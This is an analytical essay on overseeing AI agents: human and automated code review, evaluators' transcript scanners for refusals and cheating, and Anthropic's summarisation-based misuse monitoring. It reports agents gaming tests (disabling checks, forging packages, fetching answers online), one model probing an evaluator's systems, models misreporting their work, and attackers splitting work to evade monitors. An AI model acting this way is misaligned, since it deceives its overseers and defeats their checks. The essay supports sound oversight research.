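Checking takes time, and agents have left reviewers with less of it. In June 2025, a software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

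The company relied mostly on automated review to keep up. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a review in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

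The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and merge rates did not fall much. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage. Reversals also depend on someone noticing a fault, so a flaw that an agent planted for later use would not appear in these figures until someone found it.

Open-source projects have a similar shortage of human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no review on 61 percent of 33,596 pull requests by agents. Of the rest, 59 percent were reviewed only by AI tools. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, people helped review the agents' nearly as often as the humans' (about 30 percent compared with 31 percent). But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool,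 such as a request to fix an error, compared with under 2 percent on human work.

Reviewers say they want to be more careful with pull requests from agents. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, 61 percent of whom said they require more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human ones. If some uncertainty remained, 44 percent said they would block an AI-written pull request, and 19 percent said they would block a human one. Reviewers may not act this way in practice. The paper cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

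### Do written explanations help?

A good summary could in principle reduce the work of overloaded reviewers. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded faster to agents' pull requests when the descriptions were well structured. But faster responses are not necessarily more accurate, and simpler changes may be easier both to describe and to review.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on how accurately 86 programmers judged assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. The programmers saw short functions, each with an assertion written by a model. Half of the assertions were wrong, and most came with a written explanation that was exact, too strict, incomplete or incorrect. The programmers recognised 74 percent of the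 correct assertions but only 49 percent of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

Explanations did not improve participants' accuracy overall, even when they were exact. Accuracy was lowest with incomplete explanations, which left out a condition that was in the code. Participants judged 54 percent of assertions correctly with an incomplete explanation and 63 percent with none, though that difference could be chance. They also did worse with incomplete explanations than with exact ones, and that difference was statistically significant. Yet they were more confident with an incomplete explanation than with none (4.25 compared with 3.99 on a scale up to 5).

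An assertion is much smaller than a pull request, and most of the explanations came from models that are now old. Better models may leave out less. Still, an incomplete explanation has the same defect as the title that mentions 300 spelling corrections but omits the access check. The false confidence also matches what Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw when they added green ticks to an agent's trace.

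Other studies have measured trust more than accuracy. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that fuller explanations increased engineers' trust in an AI reviewer but did not make them follow its recommendations more often. It did not test flawed recommendations. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), a field study at a Swedish company, listed automatic summaries of complex pull requests among the opportunities, and false alarms and trust among the concerns. None of these studies ran the experiment most needed here, which is to give reviewers false pull request descriptions and count how many they accept.

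### Reviewing results or steps

There is a good case for reviewing only what an agent produced. A diff is usually much shorter than a trace, and it contains only the changes that will stay in the project. If the code is correct, it rarely matters that the agent tried three wrong fixes first. Counting every breach of procedure can also exaggerate the danger. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for such breaches in customer-service tasks that agents had completed with perfect scores. In 449 of the 723 instances it reports for Claude models, the agent sent the user a message and made a tool call at the same time.

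Other breaches are more serious. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that act on behalf of hospital patients. The agent achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but it broke at least one rule in 254 of those (28 percent). Most often it acted without a permission it needed, and the rule agents broke most often was one that protected the patient's privacy. Among successful runs, the share with a breach rose from 11 percent on easy cases to 45 percent on hard ones, so success is weaker evidence of proper conduct when the case is hard.

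*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) shows what checking results can and cannot catch. Some agents could not download a software package that their code needed, so they forged one outside the files they were submitting. Their code passed its tests on their own machine but failed on a clean one, where the forged package was missing, so rerunning it there was enough to catch the forgery. In 32 of 642 runs with open network access, Claude Opus 5 contacted sites that host code, and in 25 it downloaded the repository its task came from. Rerunning the code would not reveal this, because a download leaves no trace in the submitted code and copied code works just as well on a clean machine.

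A diff also doesn't show whether an agent leaked secrets. If an agent fixes a typo, reads the user's login key and sends it to a stranger, the diff will show only the corrected word. The backup of the atlas folder would produce no diff.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the reviewer reads a short report of a command's observed effects. Software compiles the report from recorded events, so it does not depend on the agent's description. It lists lasting file changes, attempts to use the network and output shown to the user. It also lists successful reads of password files and private keys, even if the command then sends or prints nothing, and counts the events it omits. When data leaves the machine, the report names the sensitive files that the same process had read earlier. These are only possible sources, because a program that reads a key and then contacts a server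 may have sent something else.

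## Government evaluators who use models to read transcripts

Government agencies that test AI models also have to choose between reviewing results and reviewing steps. They have usually published the pass rate, the share of tasks a model solves, as their main figure. It doesn't show whether a model failed because it lacked the skill, refused to try or had a broken tool. It also doesn't show whether a model that passed did the task or found the answer online. Transcripts can often show which of these happened, but they are too long for staff to read in full. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) therefore use language models for much of the reading, and both have published how they check the results.

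### Refusals behind a pass rate

In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute reviewed a test of nine models from two developers. The models worked as agents on 71 security puzzles, each with a hidden string that the agent could find only by hacking. Each model attempted each puzzle ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long. The newest model from each developer solved 55 percent of the puzzles at least once.

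Staff first read a selection of failed attempts at ten puzzles. They noticed that one model, which the institute calls B4, kept typing refusals into the tool for submitting answers. They then counted its calls to that tool and found 60,000 in 710 attempts. About 30 percent of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95 percent of B4's messages in them were variants of the same apology. B4 had not really tried in those attempts, so its pass rate was poor evidence of what it could do.

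A keyword search found the sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" in 30 percent of B4's transcripts and 10 percent of those from B5, a newer model. B5 also had warnings about the developer's usage policy in 31 percent of its transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter post about the same study, reports a 10 percent refusal rate for one agent and a 30 percent rate of policy warnings for another. It omits B4's refusals, the worst fault in the results.

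Some older models gave up on tasks without refusing them. The institute measured this by having GPT-4.1 check each of the agents' messages separately for given statements, such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". On ten unsolved puzzles, three models made such statements or asked the user for help in 20 to 60 percent of their messages. As they gave up, they tended to write longer messages and call fewer tools.

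The institute also found faults in how the models used their tools. The instructions required a tool call in every message, but three models made one in fewer than 75 percent of messages. The reasoning models from one developer hardly used their reasoning mode, although the institute had set it to "high". Other failures, such as switching back and forth between approaches or repeating the same call, were specific to one model.

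The model scan was the least thoroughly checked part of the study. Staff spot-checked positive and negative results but published no error rate. The scan also covered only a small part of the collection. Checking 90 failed attempts for one statement cost about £30, so checking all 6,390 transcripts at that price would have cost about £2,100 per statement. The scan flagged only a tiny share of B5's messages, even though the keyword search had found refusals in a tenth of its transcripts. Both results can be right, because a transcript with hundreds of messages may contain only one refusal.

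### Successes that agents had not earned

In *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched the centre's old transcripts for false successes. By their definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test implements it. In "solution contamination", the model obtains information that reveals the answer. "Grader gaming" is reward hacking aimed at the test's automatic scoring.

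| Test | Intended task | What some agents did | Successes due to cheating, as a share of all logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve security puzzles | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix bugs in real software | Looked up or installed a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix bugs in real software | Disabled checks so that the tests passed | 0.2% |
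| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Exploit a particular flaw in a server | Crashed the server by a generic attack | 4.8% |

The definition leaves out the agent's aim. CAISI's *Background* page explains that a measurement is invalid when a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. This is a sensible choice for a testing agency, because it can compare a transcript with the intended solution without inferring a motive. However, the counts don't measure how many agents were dishonest. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its instructions did not forbid agents from looking up Cybench answers or require them to use the specified flaw in CVE-Bench. An agent that crashed the server may have thought it was following the prompt.

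CAISI has since rewritten these rules. It now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in security tests to installing packages and visiting approved sites. It advises other evaluators to search transcripts for cheating, close loopholes, put every rule they intend to enforce in the prompt, and agree on common conditions for each test. It also recommends publishing transcripts. CAISI had to read other evaluators' published transcripts to discover that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access.

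In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a similar search in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It found that every model it tested tried to cheat in some of its security tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, which is much higher than CAISI's figures partly because it includes failed attempts. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible, a model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems.

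Asking the models about cheating was not a reliable way to find it. They did not consistently acknowledge that they had cheated, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often did not mention the cheating either, though sometimes a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

### From a question to a checked count

Researchers from both agencies, the evaluation group METR and several other organisations set out a common method in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). They illustrate it with *Inspect Scout*, an open-source tool from Meridian Labs that can run both keyword searches and model scans, and they call either kind of search a scanner.

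Analysts start with a question that is usually too vague to scan for, such as whether the test results are trustworthy. They read some transcripts and narrow it to something that would leave a sign in the text. For Cybench, the narrower question might be "Did the agent find the answer on the internet?"

They then write a rubric that defines each category and gives examples of what does and does not count. For example, downloading a software package is ordinary use of the internet, while opening a walkthrough of the puzzle is cheating. In their own example, Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals using the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This missed refusals that were worded differently, so they wrote a rubric with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

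CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the next step, a scan in which three models each receive the rubric, the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution. Each model returns the categories that apply, with a confidence score from 1 to 10. CAISI averages the confidence scores and counts an average of 5 or above as a detection. Without the information about the intended solution, the models often mistook legitimate solutions for unintended ones.

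The scanner also has to cite the messages that support each detection. Scanners sometimes report things that are plainly not in the transcript, and requiring citations makes this less common. It also lets a person go straight to the relevant passage. But a scanner that reports no cheating has no passage to cite, so the only way to check that result is to read the transcript.

People need to check samples of both flagged and unflagged transcripts, ideally without seeing whether the scanner flagged them. CAISI started with scanners that were deliberately too broad and flagged, for example, any use of internet search. Its staff read the flagged passages, decided which were real cheating and revised the rubric to match. They paid particular attention to cases where the three models disagreed, because these often revealed an unclear rule.

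The last step is to estimate precision, the share of flagged transcripts that contain the behaviour, and recall, the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the scanner flagged. Hamin and Edelman give neither for their cheating counts. They call the counts lower bounds because the scan may have missed cases, but this is true only if nearly all the detections were correct.

### What a sample of 200 can establish

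Suppose a scanner searches 10,000 transcripts for cheating and flags 400. Reviewers read 100 of the flagged transcripts and 100 of the others, both chosen at random, with these invented results:

| | Transcripts | Read | Cheating found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 80 | 320 |
| Not flagged | 9,600 | 100 | 1 | 96 |

Precision is 80 percent, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 71 to 87 percent. That is good enough to decide whether the flags are worth reading. The estimate of recall is

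$$\text{recall}=\frac{320}{320+96}\approx77\%$$

but it depends on the single case among the unflagged transcripts. One case in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.4 percent. The scanner may therefore have missed as few as 2 cases or as many as 520, and its recall could be anything from 38 to 99 percent.

Even if the reviewers found no cheating in the 100 unflagged transcripts, recall could still be low. If 3 percent of all unflagged transcripts contained cheating, 288 cases would have been missed and recall would be only 53 percent, yet the reviewers would still have about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in their sample (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). To show a recall of at least 90 percent, they would have to read about 800 unflagged transcripts without finding any cheating.

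Recall is also easy to miscalculate. The reviewers found 81 cases, and the scanner had flagged 80 of them, which looks like a recall of 99 percent. But each flagged transcript in the sample represents 4 transcripts, and each unflagged one represents 96, so the weighted recall is about 77 percent. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) weight transcripts in the same way in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They calculate that a usable estimate of recall requires about 100 confirmed cases, which means reading about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten contains the behaviour.

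A smaller sample can show whether a problem is common. If at least 5 percent of transcripts had a fault and human readers caught 80 percent of such faults, the chance of finding none in 75 transcripts would be at most 0.96 to the power of 75, or about 5 percent. A scanner that catches only half the faults would need about 120 transcripts to give the same assurance.

All these calculations assume that the reviewers recognise cheating when they read it. If an agent cheated in a way that left no sign in the transcript, or that nobody on the team would consider cheating, the reviewers would miss it no matter how many transcripts they sampled.

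### Measured accuracy

A scanner can be very accurate when the behaviour is explicit. Dubois and colleagues built a refusal scanner that achieved an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 transcripts (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). However, one of the researchers wrote the labels, and the paper identifies the scanner as GPT-5 in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next.

Mohl and colleagues set a harder test. Their scanners looked for four flaws that can make a test result misleading, in transcripts from tests that were mostly new to the scanners. They compared the verdicts with human labels:

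| Flaw | Recall, GPT-5.4 | False alarms, GPT-5.4 | Recall, Sonnet 4.6 | False alarms, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could see the answer | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| The agent could succeed by guessing | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| The answer format was unclear | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
| A tool was broken | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

Each false-alarm rate is the share of transcripts without the flaw that were wrongly flagged. Because broken tools were rare and the false-alarm rate for them was 11 percent, the published scores imply that only about one in six of GPT-5.4's flags for this flaw was right. Many of the recall figures are also very uncertain. For example, the 74 percent recall for broken tools has a confidence interval from 42 to 100 percent.

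Many of the errors occurred because the scanners lacked context. One test leaves out software packages so that the agent has to install them, and the scanners reported the missing packages as a fault. In CVE-Bench, where agents are supposed to look for information they should not have, the scanners flagged almost every transcript for access to the answer.

The scanners found real problems that had gone unreported. In one task, an agent had to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the resulting plot. The agent opened the plotting script and copied the labels from the code. The scanner cited the messages where this happened, and the human grader gave the case the highest severity. However, the graders could see the scanners' output while labelling the test transcripts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

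The British institute's cheating monitor has no published accuracy figures. Staff revised it several times to reduce false alarms and estimated how much it missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. This is a fair test for familiar kinds of cheating, but not for the kinds people tend to overlook, since the examples don't include them.

### Locating the error

To fix an agent, or work out who was responsible for a failure, people need to know which step went wrong. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is an early test of whether models can find that step, using 148 traces of agents doing web research or fixing software. Experts marked 841 errors in the traces by type and by "span", a unit such as one model call or tool call. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, got both the type and the location right in only 11 percent of cases.

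A newer model did little better when it had to read a whole trace at once. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) gave the same task to GPT-5.4, which scored 14.6 percent on the research traces and 1.4 percent on the longer software traces. When the paper's framework had the model assess one span at a time and added separate checks on the whole trace, the scores rose to 61.6 and 63.8 percent. The British institute had also found that its scanner worked better on single messages than on whole transcripts.

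The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a company whose business is evaluating AI systems, and the score counts only how many of the reported errors were right, so missed errors don't lower it. The expert labels are also inconsistent. When an agent made the same malformed call several times in a row, the experts sometimes marked the model's message as the error and sometimes the tool's response. *TRAIL* can be hard even for a scanner that understands the trace. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that GPT-4o, a much older model, never picked the exact step, while a rule of always picking the middle step was right in 10 percent of research traces and 3 percent of software traces.

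Later tests have more traces. *CodeTracer* (2026) has step-by-step labels for 4,354 traces from coding agents. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 traces from research agents, each with about 12 spans. When simply asked to find the errors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 score of 22 percent and identified the first error in 11 percent of traces. The researchers then had it list the agent's claims, check the evidence for each and trace which later steps relied on unsupported ones. This raised the scores to 55 and 24 percent, but the model still found the first error in only 12 percent of the harder traces.

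The first error is often an unsupported assumption that looks harmless until a later step depends on it. The final answer may still be correct. In the larger collection from which Wang and colleagues drew their test, 37 percent of successful traces contained errors.

A human reviewer may not need the exact step. The method in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) came within five steps of the critical error in 72.8 percent of cases, which could save a good deal of reading. It chose the right step or one up to three steps too early in 50.2 percent, which matters more for software that has to stop an agent in time. None of these tests used the strongest models of autumn 2026. The success of Yang and colleagues' detector, which uses GPT-6 Astra, suggests that newer models may well be better at locating errors too.

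### Patterns that nobody listed

A scanner with a rubric looks for behaviour that somebody has already described. Evaluators also want to know about behaviour they didn't expect, but they can't estimate the scan's recall for it because nobody has a list of what the scan missed.

The research lab Transluce built Docent partly for open-ended searches, in which a user can ask what went wrong across a set of transcripts without specifying a fault. On a test called InterCode, Docent found that agents kept trying to use software packages that were not installed. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6 to 78 percent, which is unusually good confirmation because the fix tested the explanation directly. Docent also flagged a run in which GPT-4o, after repeated failures, began to write nonsense about "chestnut facts". Mohl and colleagues mention that researchers who had collected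 21,730 agent runs used Docent to find a bug that leaked test data to one of the agents.

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a newer tool from the British institute, is meant to make a whole run easy to survey. It divides a transcript into phases, labels each phase by activity and places the labels on a timeline, with links to the underlying messages. Transect applies the same analysis to every run of a given kind, whereas Docent is better suited to exploring with new questions. The researchers tried Transect on an agent that had to write a machine-learning paper. The agent made 554 tool calls, started 79 sub-agents and generated 13 million tokens, 89 percent of them by the sub-agents. The timeline showed a lot of operational work and writing but little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses.

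That gap would be hard to notice by reading individual messages. But a timeline can only show that an activity is missing if the analysts included it in their list of labels. Transect also classifies sub-agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. It can compare the verdicts of several models, but Pilditch and colleagues caution that agreement between models does not make a label correct.

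CAISI and Dubois and colleagues both recommend including an "other" category in the rubric so that the scanner can record behaviour that fits none of the definitions. The scanner must still recognise that the behaviour is odd. Methods without a rubric are also useful, such as reading transcripts at random and investigating any that are unusually long or contain far too many calls to one tool. B4's refusals were discovered this way. The UK AI Security Institute's most serious incident, in July 2026, also began with an anomaly outside any rubric. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

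## Anthropic's hierarchical summaries and the 2025 espionage campaign

The government evaluators' scanners read one transcript at a time, so they can't detect harm that is visible only across many transcripts. For example, a person who asks an agent to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The transcript of one click is the same in both cases, and the fraud shows only over hundreds of sessions.

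In October 2024, Anthropic released computer use, a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025), Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described how the company monitors the feature by summarising each exchange with the model and then summarising the summaries. Anthropic uses this method alongside ordinary classifiers, which score each exchange for particular kinds of harm.

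### How ordinary sessions become evidence

A classifier can't detect a click farm by adding up its scores, because every click scores close to zero. A likelihood ratio for a user's sessions taken together can still differ from 1, even if the ratio for each session is 1. Multiplying the separate ratios gives the combined ratio only if the sessions are independent of each other, and one user's sessions seldom are.

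Suppose, with invented figures, that each session visits one of 100 websites, and that every site is equally likely whether the user is a tester or a click farm. The site in any one session is then no evidence of the user's aim. But testers return to the same site in 95 percent of their next sessions, while a click farm picks a site at random each time and returns in only 1 percent. If two consecutive sessions visit different sites, the ratio is

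$$\frac{P(\text{different sites}\mid\text{click farm})}{P(\text{different sites}\mid\text{testing})}=\frac{0.99}{0.05}\approx20$$

Each session alone has a ratio of 1, but the two together have a ratio of about 20. A monitor can use this evidence only if it has the name of the site from each session and compares the sessions.

### From single interactions to a ranked list

Anthropic's method starts with an interaction, meaning one prompt and the model's reply. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. A model compresses it to a few hundred tokens under fixed headings, including the user's intent, which the model infers, any real-world outcome, and details such as the languages used. Sumers and colleagues kept the summariser's exact instructions secret to make it harder to attack.

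A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary that breaks down what the user has been doing, discusses possible harms and cites representative interactions. If a user has 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each, the originals total 30 million tokens, too many for a model to read at once. At 300 tokens each, the summaries total 90,000.

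To help staff decide which users to look at first, the instructions define several tiers of harm, with examples, and the model assigns a tier to each summary. A reviewer reads the usage summary and, if it seems to show a violation, opens the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's prompts. If the reviewer confirms a violation, the user may get a warning or a ban.

Anthropic also instructs the summariser to flag anything plainly harmful that is not among the examples. This is how the system caught attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful use Anthropic found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

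### How well the summaries matched the originals

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries of interactions with the original text, using both real traffic and internal tests that imitated misuse. They rated each summary's accuracy and completeness as "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No", and counted "Yes" or "Mostly" as good enough to decide whether there was harm. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough and 98 percent complete enough. The summariser was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, so current summaries are probably better.

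These are good results for single interactions, but they don't measure how often the system finds misuse. A rating of "Mostly" allows minor omissions, and in any one session of a click farm, leaving out the name of the website would look like one.

Usage summaries are harder to check because they contain broader inferences. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found the summaries highly reliable in practice. They also measured the precision and recall of the harm tiers against reviewers' judgements and used the results to improve the instructions, but they give no figures. The recall measurement could be misleading because, as they describe the process, reviewers opened the original prompts only after agreeing that the usage summary looked suspicious. If a summary had left out the evidence, the reviewer would have had no reason to open them.

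Sumers and colleagues present the method as early research with room to improve. They were working on automated measures of summary quality.

### What three levels of summary lose

Every round of summarising is another chance to lose a detail. Suppose a monitor has three levels, for interactions, accounts and groups of accounts. If a decisive detail reaches a level, that level keeps it with probability 0.9. The chance that the detail reaches the reviewer is then

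$$0.9^3=0.729$$

or about 73 percent. To raise this to 95 percent, each level would have to keep the detail 98.3 percent of the time. Anthropic's published method has two levels, and at 0.9 each they would keep the detail 81 percent of the time.

In one version of the atlas backup, for example, the decisive detail is that the agent took the server's address from a web page. The summary of that interaction might include this detail, but the summary at the next level has to cover 300 interactions in about a page, and might describe them as "routine development work and backups".

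Repetition and targeted searches both improve the odds, as these invented figures show:

| Decisive detail | Kept at interaction level | Kept at account level | Kept at group level | Reaches the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurs once, and nobody is looking for it | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| Occurs in five interactions, and nobody is looking for it | 99.999% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Occurs once, and every summariser has instructions to report it | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

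The second row assumes that the five summaries lose the detail independently. This is optimistic, because a summariser that treats website names as unimportant will probably omit them all five times.

Searching for known concerns works best for details that are recognisable on their own, such as an upload to an address found on a web page. Software can also run the search on the original interactions and send the results straight to the reviewer, so that no later summary can leave them out. This produces more false alarms, because even a low error rate per interaction adds up across an account's hundreds of interactions.

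A search for known concerns misses any that nobody thought to list. The instruction to flag anything plainly harmful helps with explosives, because a single interaction reveals the danger. It does little against a click farm, where no single interaction looks suspicious and useful details, such as the site and the time, seem too minor to mention. It would be safer to have ordinary software copy these details into fixed fields of every summary, whether or not they seem relevant.

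### An attack spread across many accounts

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that by August 2025 the company was also using hierarchical summarisation to look for harmful cyber activity. It gives automated influence operations as another example of harm that may be visible only in aggregate. Anthropic complements the summaries with Clio, a tool that groups conversations from many users by topic. The company's threat intelligence team also looks for unusual spikes in account activity and compares Anthropic's records with outside reports.

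The following month, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code. It disclosed the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, testified about the campaign to Congress in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He said the operators split the work into tasks that each seemed harmless, presented it as ethical security testing and spread it across many accounts.

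Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of requests that the model had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In a shorter post about the case, Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. Anthropic originally gave the peak speed in that post as thousands of requests per second, but corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

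The 80 to 90 percent figure apparently leaves out much of the preparation. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the software that coordinated the attacks, which he called the hardest part. The operators also had to check the model's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes reported obtaining login details that did not work. Coding agents also overstate their results in reports to developers.

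### How Anthropic noticed

Anthropic has disclosed little about how it detected the campaign. Its report attributes the detection to the "sustained nature of the attack". Graham testified that the company has several automated systems, including classifiers for cyber activity and YARA rules, which search for set patterns in data. One of these systems triggered an investigation by staff within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the campaign and banned accounts as they identified them. Neither the report nor Graham's testimony mentions hierarchical summarisation, so the case can't be counted as a success for that method.

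Two weeks is a long time when a model can do hours of an attacker's work between approvals. LaCasse reports in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that, according to Graham, the attackers partly evaded detection by hiding their location and splitting the work into smaller parts. Anthropic would have flagged the activity sooner if it had known the users were in China.

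Combining many records also provided some of the evidence about who the attackers were. Klein told CyberScoop that the group worked mostly from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed inactive on a Chinese holiday, and Graham mentioned lunch breaks. Weeks of requests during office hours suggest a workplace and a time zone in a way that a single request cannot, though such a pattern is easy to fake. Anthropic also relied on overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and on evidence that it did not make public.

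### What outsiders could check

Many security researchers complained that the report gave them almost nothing to verify or use. Kevin Beaumont pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their logs. He added that the techniques were standard and that existing tools could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to step in.

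The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts Anthropic's report with one the security company Volexity published a month earlier. Volexity also suspected a China-linked group of using language models, but its report included indicators and described the group's techniques. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence.

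Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This partly answers Beaumont, because those organisations could search their own systems. It does not answer Easterly, because the estimate of the model's share and the account of the detection still rest on records that only Anthropic holds, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how capable its models appear. The figure of 80 to 90 percent therefore deserves less confidence than the existence of the campaign, which seems well enough supported, since Anthropic notified victims and authorities who could have contradicted it.

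The next major disclosure, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), was easier to check because it lists indicators for a Russian espionage operation and names the malware involved. Microsoft had independently described the same method of theft in July. Anthropic also reports that the way of working it documented in 2025 has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

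### Choosing the unit of review

A monitor's unit of review is the set of records that it judges together. The click farm and the espionage campaign need different units:

| Unit | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One call or request | A plainly harmful request | A click that belongs to a click farm |
| Session | Steps that are harmful in combination | A user who does one step per session |
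| Account | Hundreds of similar sessions by one user | An attack that operators divide among accounts |
| Group of accounts | Shared targets, network addresses or working hours | Work that attackers do with another company's model |

The usage summaries would work well for detecting a click farm that runs on one account. They would be less effective against the espionage campaign, because each account held only part of the work. Another level of summary could connect the accounts, but only if the lower-level summaries kept the targets' names. Anthropic shared its indicators with other AI developers partly because attackers can also move between companies.

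An account can also have more than one user. In a case from the 2026 report, criminals used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A summary of everything done with such a key might mix the criminals' work with the owner's, so reviewers would need to divide the account's activity, for example by network address, before judging it.

Grouping accounts into larger units creates more false alarms. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a rule that wrongly links one pair in a billion would still produce about 500 false links. It therefore makes sense to start from an account that another detector has flagged and look for accounts connected to it. Anthropic's investigators seem to have done roughly this.

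### The cost in privacy

Summaries reduce how much private text people have to read, because a reviewer can dismiss an account after reading a page. But a summary of a whole account can reveal more than any single conversation. For example, it might put an illness the user mentioned in March next to a plan to resign mentioned in June. Summaries therefore need at least the same access rules as the original text, and Anthropic applies those rules to them.

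Privacy also limits how well anyone can evaluate this kind of monitoring. To show that a scanner finds 90 percent of cases, evaluators may have to read hundreds of transcripts it did not flag. With customer data, this means reading the conversations of people nobody suspects. Sumers and colleagues cite privacy and the volume of traffic as reasons not to have people review unflagged conversations. A developer could instead plant test accounts with known misuse and count how many the monitor finds, but this covers only misuse the testers can imagine.

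The larger drawback is that the company must store requests so that a monitor can compare them. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse is detectable only across many requests. On its privacy site, Anthropic gives the examples of state-sponsored espionage and of a user rewording the same request hundreds of times until the model complies. Automated systems review the stored text, and by default no employee can read it.

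Thirty days of stored logs would have covered the two weeks that Anthropic took to detect the 2025 campaign. A more patient group could spread its work over several months, and only part of the logs of that work would be in storage at any time.

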